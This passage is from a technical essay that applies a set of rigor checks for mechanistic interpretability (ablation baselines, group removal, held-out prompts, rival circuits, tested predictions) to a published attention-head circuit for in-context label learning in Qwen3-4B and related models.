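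$\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}^*$ also respond differently to an ordinary patch. Reversing the first value in $\mathcal{M}$ reverses the answer, but in $\mathcal{M}^*$ it has no effect, because the answer is a copy of the second value. The two networks look equivalent only if "reversing the first value" in $\mathcal{M}^*$ also changes how the network computes the second. A researcher who reports that an account held under every intervention therefore needs to specify the interventions and how the account translates into activations.

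Even then, two conflicting accounts might predict the same result for every input, patch and ablation, and no experiment could decide between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, both used by physicists, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

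## Checking a published circuit step by step

Gao and Gao's November 2026 account of learning from examples is a good claim to test with the checks, because Gao and Gao ran many controls and reported the predictions that failed.

Each prompt contains up to twelve lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". It ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model should continue with the label for that kind of sentence. The main model is Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 attention heads in 36 layers. Gao and Gao repeated much of the work in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They score each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about 7 times as probable as the wrong one.

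In their account, the model uses the labels in the prompt as a small memory:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers, the writers, copy the class of each example sentence (complaint or compliment, say) to the label after it.
2. At the final arrow, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend from the arrow to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
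4. Copier heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits, while 24 brake heads lower the logit of the most recent label.

A gate of sixteen early heads controls the readers by detecting whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, and the model favours no label.

The best evidence for the memory comes from patching between prompts that differ in one respect. A position's key affects how much a head attends to it, and its value is what the head copies. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt lowered the margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the labels' values in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of that drop. Replacing one example sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the labels' keys in those layers lowered it by 2.35. A different sentence of the same class made almost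 no difference (+0.08).

### The checks and what they cost

The steps below start with questions a reader can answer from the paper's text, then test the set of components, and finally test what the components compute.

| Check | Failure it exposes | Strongest claim a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the level of claim | Evidence for a weaker claim than the one made | None yet |
| 2. Compare size with baselines | Surplus parts, or a test that anything passes | These components do better than the same number of others |
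| 3. Remove components in groups | Cancelling parts and hidden backups | The model relies on these groups for these prompts |
| 4. Vary the ablation | A score that depends on one replacement value | The circuit does the task under every setting tried |
| 5. Test on unselected prompts | Overfitting, and mistakes the circuit doesn't share | The circuit answers as the model does on prompts of this kind |
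| 6. Compare a learned direction with the whole state | An effect through a route the model doesn't use | The direction's effect is one that the state at that place also has |
| 7. Look for rival circuits | Another circuit that fits equally well | No rival tried so far fits as well |
| 8. Test the account's predictions | A false algorithm for the right components | The account holds where the rival accounts tested predict something else |

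Most of these checks take little compute. Random baselines, a second replacement value, new prompts and whole-state patching each add a fixed number of runs per prompt. For a circuit of 67 heads, removing single heads takes 67 tests and removing pairs takes 2,211, but testing every group takes $2^{67}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$, and each additional head doubles that number. Full completeness and minimality with a free choice of $K$ both have this problem, as does listing every rival circuit, so researchers have to sample.

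Hadad and colleagues offer a partial shortcut for checking circuit size. They look for small groups of components whose removal from the whole model makes it unfaithful. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each such group, which sets a minimum size. But Qwen3-4B has about 254 million groups of three heads to search, and the assumption about adding components fails when components cancel each other's effects.

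In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues recommend similar checks, including testing on null baselines and reporting negative cases. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

### 1. The level of claim

Gao and Gao claim to describe both a circuit and the algorithm it implements, so they need evidence for mechanistic correctness. They limit the claim to choosing between two labels for short sentences, with at most twelve examples. They also specify which steps depend on a few named heads and which depend on a large population.

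Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, think authors should list the assumptions under which their experiments support a causal claim, test at least one, and explain what changes if it fails. For activation patching, this includes assuming that the patch doesn't activate a dormant route. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined in detail had a section on these assumptions. Gao and Gao's paper doesn't have one either, so readers have to work out the assumptions behind each experiment themselves.

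### 2. Size and baselines

The first thing to check is how much of the model the test left running, because the whole model passes faithfulness and completeness trivially. Gao and Gao kept 67 heads at the query position (the final arrow) and replaced the output of every other head there. At all other positions, every head ran normally. They acknowledge that the test therefore covers only how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them. The writers and the repeat detectors are among the 67 heads, but their claimed roles are at the label tokens, where the test changes nothing. The test also replaced only heads, so every MLP kept running. In a separate experiment, removing the MLPs outside the late layers worsened performance by 1.1 nats with symbol labels.

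Gao and Gao screened heads one at a time and, as a result, added 12 to the 67. They later added 110 more that matter when the labels are meaningful words, bringing the total to 189, or 16% of the model's heads. The margins under resample ablation are below, with the distance from the intact model's margin in brackets.

| Heads kept at the arrow | Symbol labels (foo, bar) | Rare-word labels (zorp, quil) |
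|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 (0.28) | 0.67 (0.47) |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 (0.89) | 2.40 (1.26) |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 (0.65) | 0.16 (0.98) |
| None | −0.14 (0.69) | 0.19 (0.95) |

Both named sets do the task much better than random heads. But faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues defined it, is the distance in brackets, and by that measure the 189-head circuit is worse than keeping no heads at all. It more than doubles the model's margin. Gao and Gao regard this as a success, since most of the late heads they left out act as brakes. That is a fair reading if the claim is that the circuit can do the task, but not if the claim is that it behaves like the model. The 79-head circuit is closer to the model, though it keeps only 49% of the margin with symbol labels and 59% with rare words. (Gao and Gao give about 60% for both.)

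The 189-head circuit did better with real words as labels. The part of the margin that depends on the examples was 2.87 nats in the intact model and 2.71 in the circuit.

Gao and Gao did not test whether the circuit included unnecessary heads, for example by removing the least important ones first. In layers 20–27, only 11 of the 33 named heads worsened the result by more than 0.02 nats when removed alone. The other 22 may be unnecessary, or other heads may compensate when one of them is removed.

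### 3. Removing heads in groups

Removing parts one at a time misses redundant parts and overrates parts that cancel each other, as in the toy models of Niels and Iván. Here it would make almost no part of the circuit seem to matter. No single removal in Qwen lowered the margin by more than 0.14 nats, and removing any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing the 24 brakes raised it by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads.

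The effects of single heads also aren't additive. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 22–23 together loses 0.36 nats, but the effects of removing each one separately sum to a loss of only 0.01. Removing some of them helps only while the others are present. The single-head screens that Gao and Gao used to extend their circuit could therefore easily have misjudged some heads.

On minimality, Gao and Gao acknowledge that their account departs from a sparse circuit. No head writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least $\lceil 1.3/0.2 \rceil = 7$ heads. This rules out a single head carrying the answer, but it doesn't show that the model needs 90 readers. They did not run the original minimality test, which tests a head with some of the others already removed.

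They did check whether a few strong readers could replace the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers raised the loss by 0.89 nats with rare-word labels. Multiplying the remaining three readers' output by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers therefore seem to contribute information that these three lack.

Completeness in the original sense also remains untested. A computationally feasible version of the test would remove each of the seven named kinds of head from both the circuit and the model, at the positions where those heads act, and compare the results.

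### 4. Varying the ablation

Gao and Gao first replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text. With rare-word labels, keeping the 67 heads gave a margin of −0.79, compared with −0.83 for keeping a random set and −0.82 for keeping none. They conclude that these averages can't be used to rank circuits. The ordinary-text average was 2.5 times further from the heads' normal outputs than an average over the task's own prompts, and replacing about a thousand heads with it puts the late layers in an unusual state. They switched to averages over prompts with the same two labels, and to resampling from such prompts.

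The argument is reasonable, since a test that gives a circuit the same score as no circuit is no evidence for or against it. But choosing a reference value because it makes one's circuit look better than random heads would be circular, so the measured distance is the stronger reason for the choice. The new reference also makes the task easier, an effect described in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Every replacement comes from a prompt with the same two labels, so it can preserve the information that the answer is one of them.

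Small mistakes in matching prompts can matter as much as the choice of method. In the first version of the resampling test, each replacement came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels. Correcting this mistake moved the 79-head circuit's score with symbol labels from 0.49 nats above the intact margin to 0.28 nats below it.

The circuit-only test ablates whole heads, so it doesn't test the connections between them. Gao and Gao tested some of those connections separately. With rare-word labels, patching in the 20 readers' outputs from a prompt with the opposite answer reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts. A quarter to a third of that effect went through the late attention heads, about 40% went through the late MLPs, and the rest reached the logits directly. The copier heads in the account are therefore one of three routes. In Llama, the readers'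 effect didn't depend on the late layers at all.

They also split each prompt's margin exactly into what every component contributed:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_\ell w \cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the starting vector at the arrow, $a_i$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs, $w$ is the direction that separates the two labels' logits, and $\rho$ is the final rescaling. The sum matched the model's margin to within about 0.05 nats on average. Gao and Gao point out that this match does not test faithfulness. The equation is an identity, so it would hold just as well in a model with random weights. It shows which components contributed directly to the answer, but not whether the named heads could produce it without the others.

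### 5. Prompts not used for selection

Gao and Gao chose their groups of heads on one sample of prompts and tested them on another, which gave the figures of 0.74 nats for the readers and 1.39 for the brakes. In Llama, the same procedure gave a loss of 0.56 for 20 readers and a gain of 1.90 for 24 brakes, compared with 0.00 and 0.12 for random heads. They call this "completeness under selection". It is good evidence that the groups aren't an accident of the first sample, although the new prompts came from the same pools of sentences. It doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

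On a set of natural concepts, such as English versus Spanish and questions versus statements, the named heads alone came within 0.05 nats of Qwen's margin when the labels were foo and bar. The heads exceeded that margin by 0.96 nats when the labels were rare words.

All of these are average margins, so they can't show whether the circuit gives the model's answer on each prompt, including when the model is wrong. A circuit that doubles the model's margin probably corrects some of its mistakes. Counting agreement separately on the model's right and wrong answers would take little work, but it is best done under more than one ablation because the results can differ. The manual IOI circuit in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reproduced few of GPT-2 small's errors under mean ablation but 40.6% of them under resampling. Measuring agreement on new prompts, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* does,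 would also help show whether the 79 or the 189 heads match the model more closely.

### 6. The gate direction and the whole state

A learned direction can change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. The gate in this account is a direction in the residual stream at the arrow. Gao and Gao fitted it to separate prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them. Unlike DAS, this procedure doesn't select for large effects on the answer.

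On prompts without repeats, Gao and Gao added the direction at the strength the model uses. This lowered the score for the first token, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers. Copying the whole state from a prompt with repeats lowered it by 1.5 to 3.9 nats, and adding a random direction changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The direction passes this comparison, at least for attention, but they do not report the same comparison for the margin.

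Adding the direction also widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels by 0.34 to 0.48 nats, but copying the whole state did not widen it, so this smaller effect is not evidence that the gate normally improves the matching.

The route from the gate to the answer is only partly known. With the repeat detectors removed, adding the direction raised the margin by 0.58 nats on prompts without repeats. The margin still rose by 0.43 nats when Gao and Gao kept the direction from influencing where the 20 readers attend. So about a quarter of the effect takes the claimed route, or about a third when the direction is added at double strength. A search found no other specific route for the rest. The repeat detectors also account for only part of the signal. Removing the 16 detectors lowered it from +18.3 to −0.3 on prompts with repeats, about halfway to the −21 found on prompts without them.

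### 7. Rival circuits

Different circuits can pass the same tests, and Gao and Gao did not run an independent search to see whether it would return other heads. They have some evidence against a second pathway, since removing the 189 heads from the instruction-tuned model hurt performance about as much as removing every head (0.61 and 0.60 nats with symbol labels). But there could still be several alternative circuits within the 189 heads.

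*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gives a different account of learning from examples, for symbolic reasoning tasks. In the circuit it studies, some heads convert tokens into abstract variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and a third group retrieves the actual token. Both accounts end with heads that fetch a token from the prompt, but only this one has a step that works on patterns of variables. The tasks differ, so both accounts could be right. Researchers could compare them directly by removing each set of heads from the same model and testing it on both kinds of prompt.

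Comparisons like this are valid only when the methods match. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one network's mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their experiments weren't comparable.

### 8. The account's own predictions

Gao and Gao made several predictions that could have failed. One was how much attention a reader gives to the matching labels. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match, this share should be

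$$\frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + c}$$

where $L$ is the score of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and $c$ covers the first token and everything else. They fitted $L$ and $c$ for each head on twelve-example prompts. The formula then predicted the shares on prompts with one label per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. The researchers had set 0.07 as the largest acceptable median error, and the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13. One reader gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine, so matching labels seem to share a fixed amount of attention. These results are still consistent with a lookup, but the formula doesn't describe how the lookup works on longer prompts.

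Other predictions failed too. Gao and Gao expected that training on prompts with many examples would strengthen the brakes, but it didn't. They also expected that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would reduce performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The measured drop was 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Some of their predictions could hardly fail. For example, they would count the account as false if another model had no position where the label-reading heads put unused attention. But attention weights always sum to 1, so heads that aren't reading the labels have to attend to something else. Finding such a position is therefore weak evidence for this particular account.

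An experiment on word parity was a better test. Qwen can't learn from examples to label words by parity, and Gao and Gao think this is because it never represents the class in a usable form. If the rest of the account is right, supplying the class by hand should make the lookup work. They wrote the class direction into the matching labels and the final arrow, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Writing it in only one of the two places had almost no effect.

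Gao and Gao also studied why the gate exists by training small transformers from scratch. The first six models learned the task without a gate. Gao and Gao reasoned that copying had always been the right choice in training, so they trained five more models in which copying helped only when a label repeated. Four learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Adding or removing the gate signal had the expected effect in only some of these four, and none could be switched fully both ways. The fitted direction is therefore probably only part of the gate in these models too.
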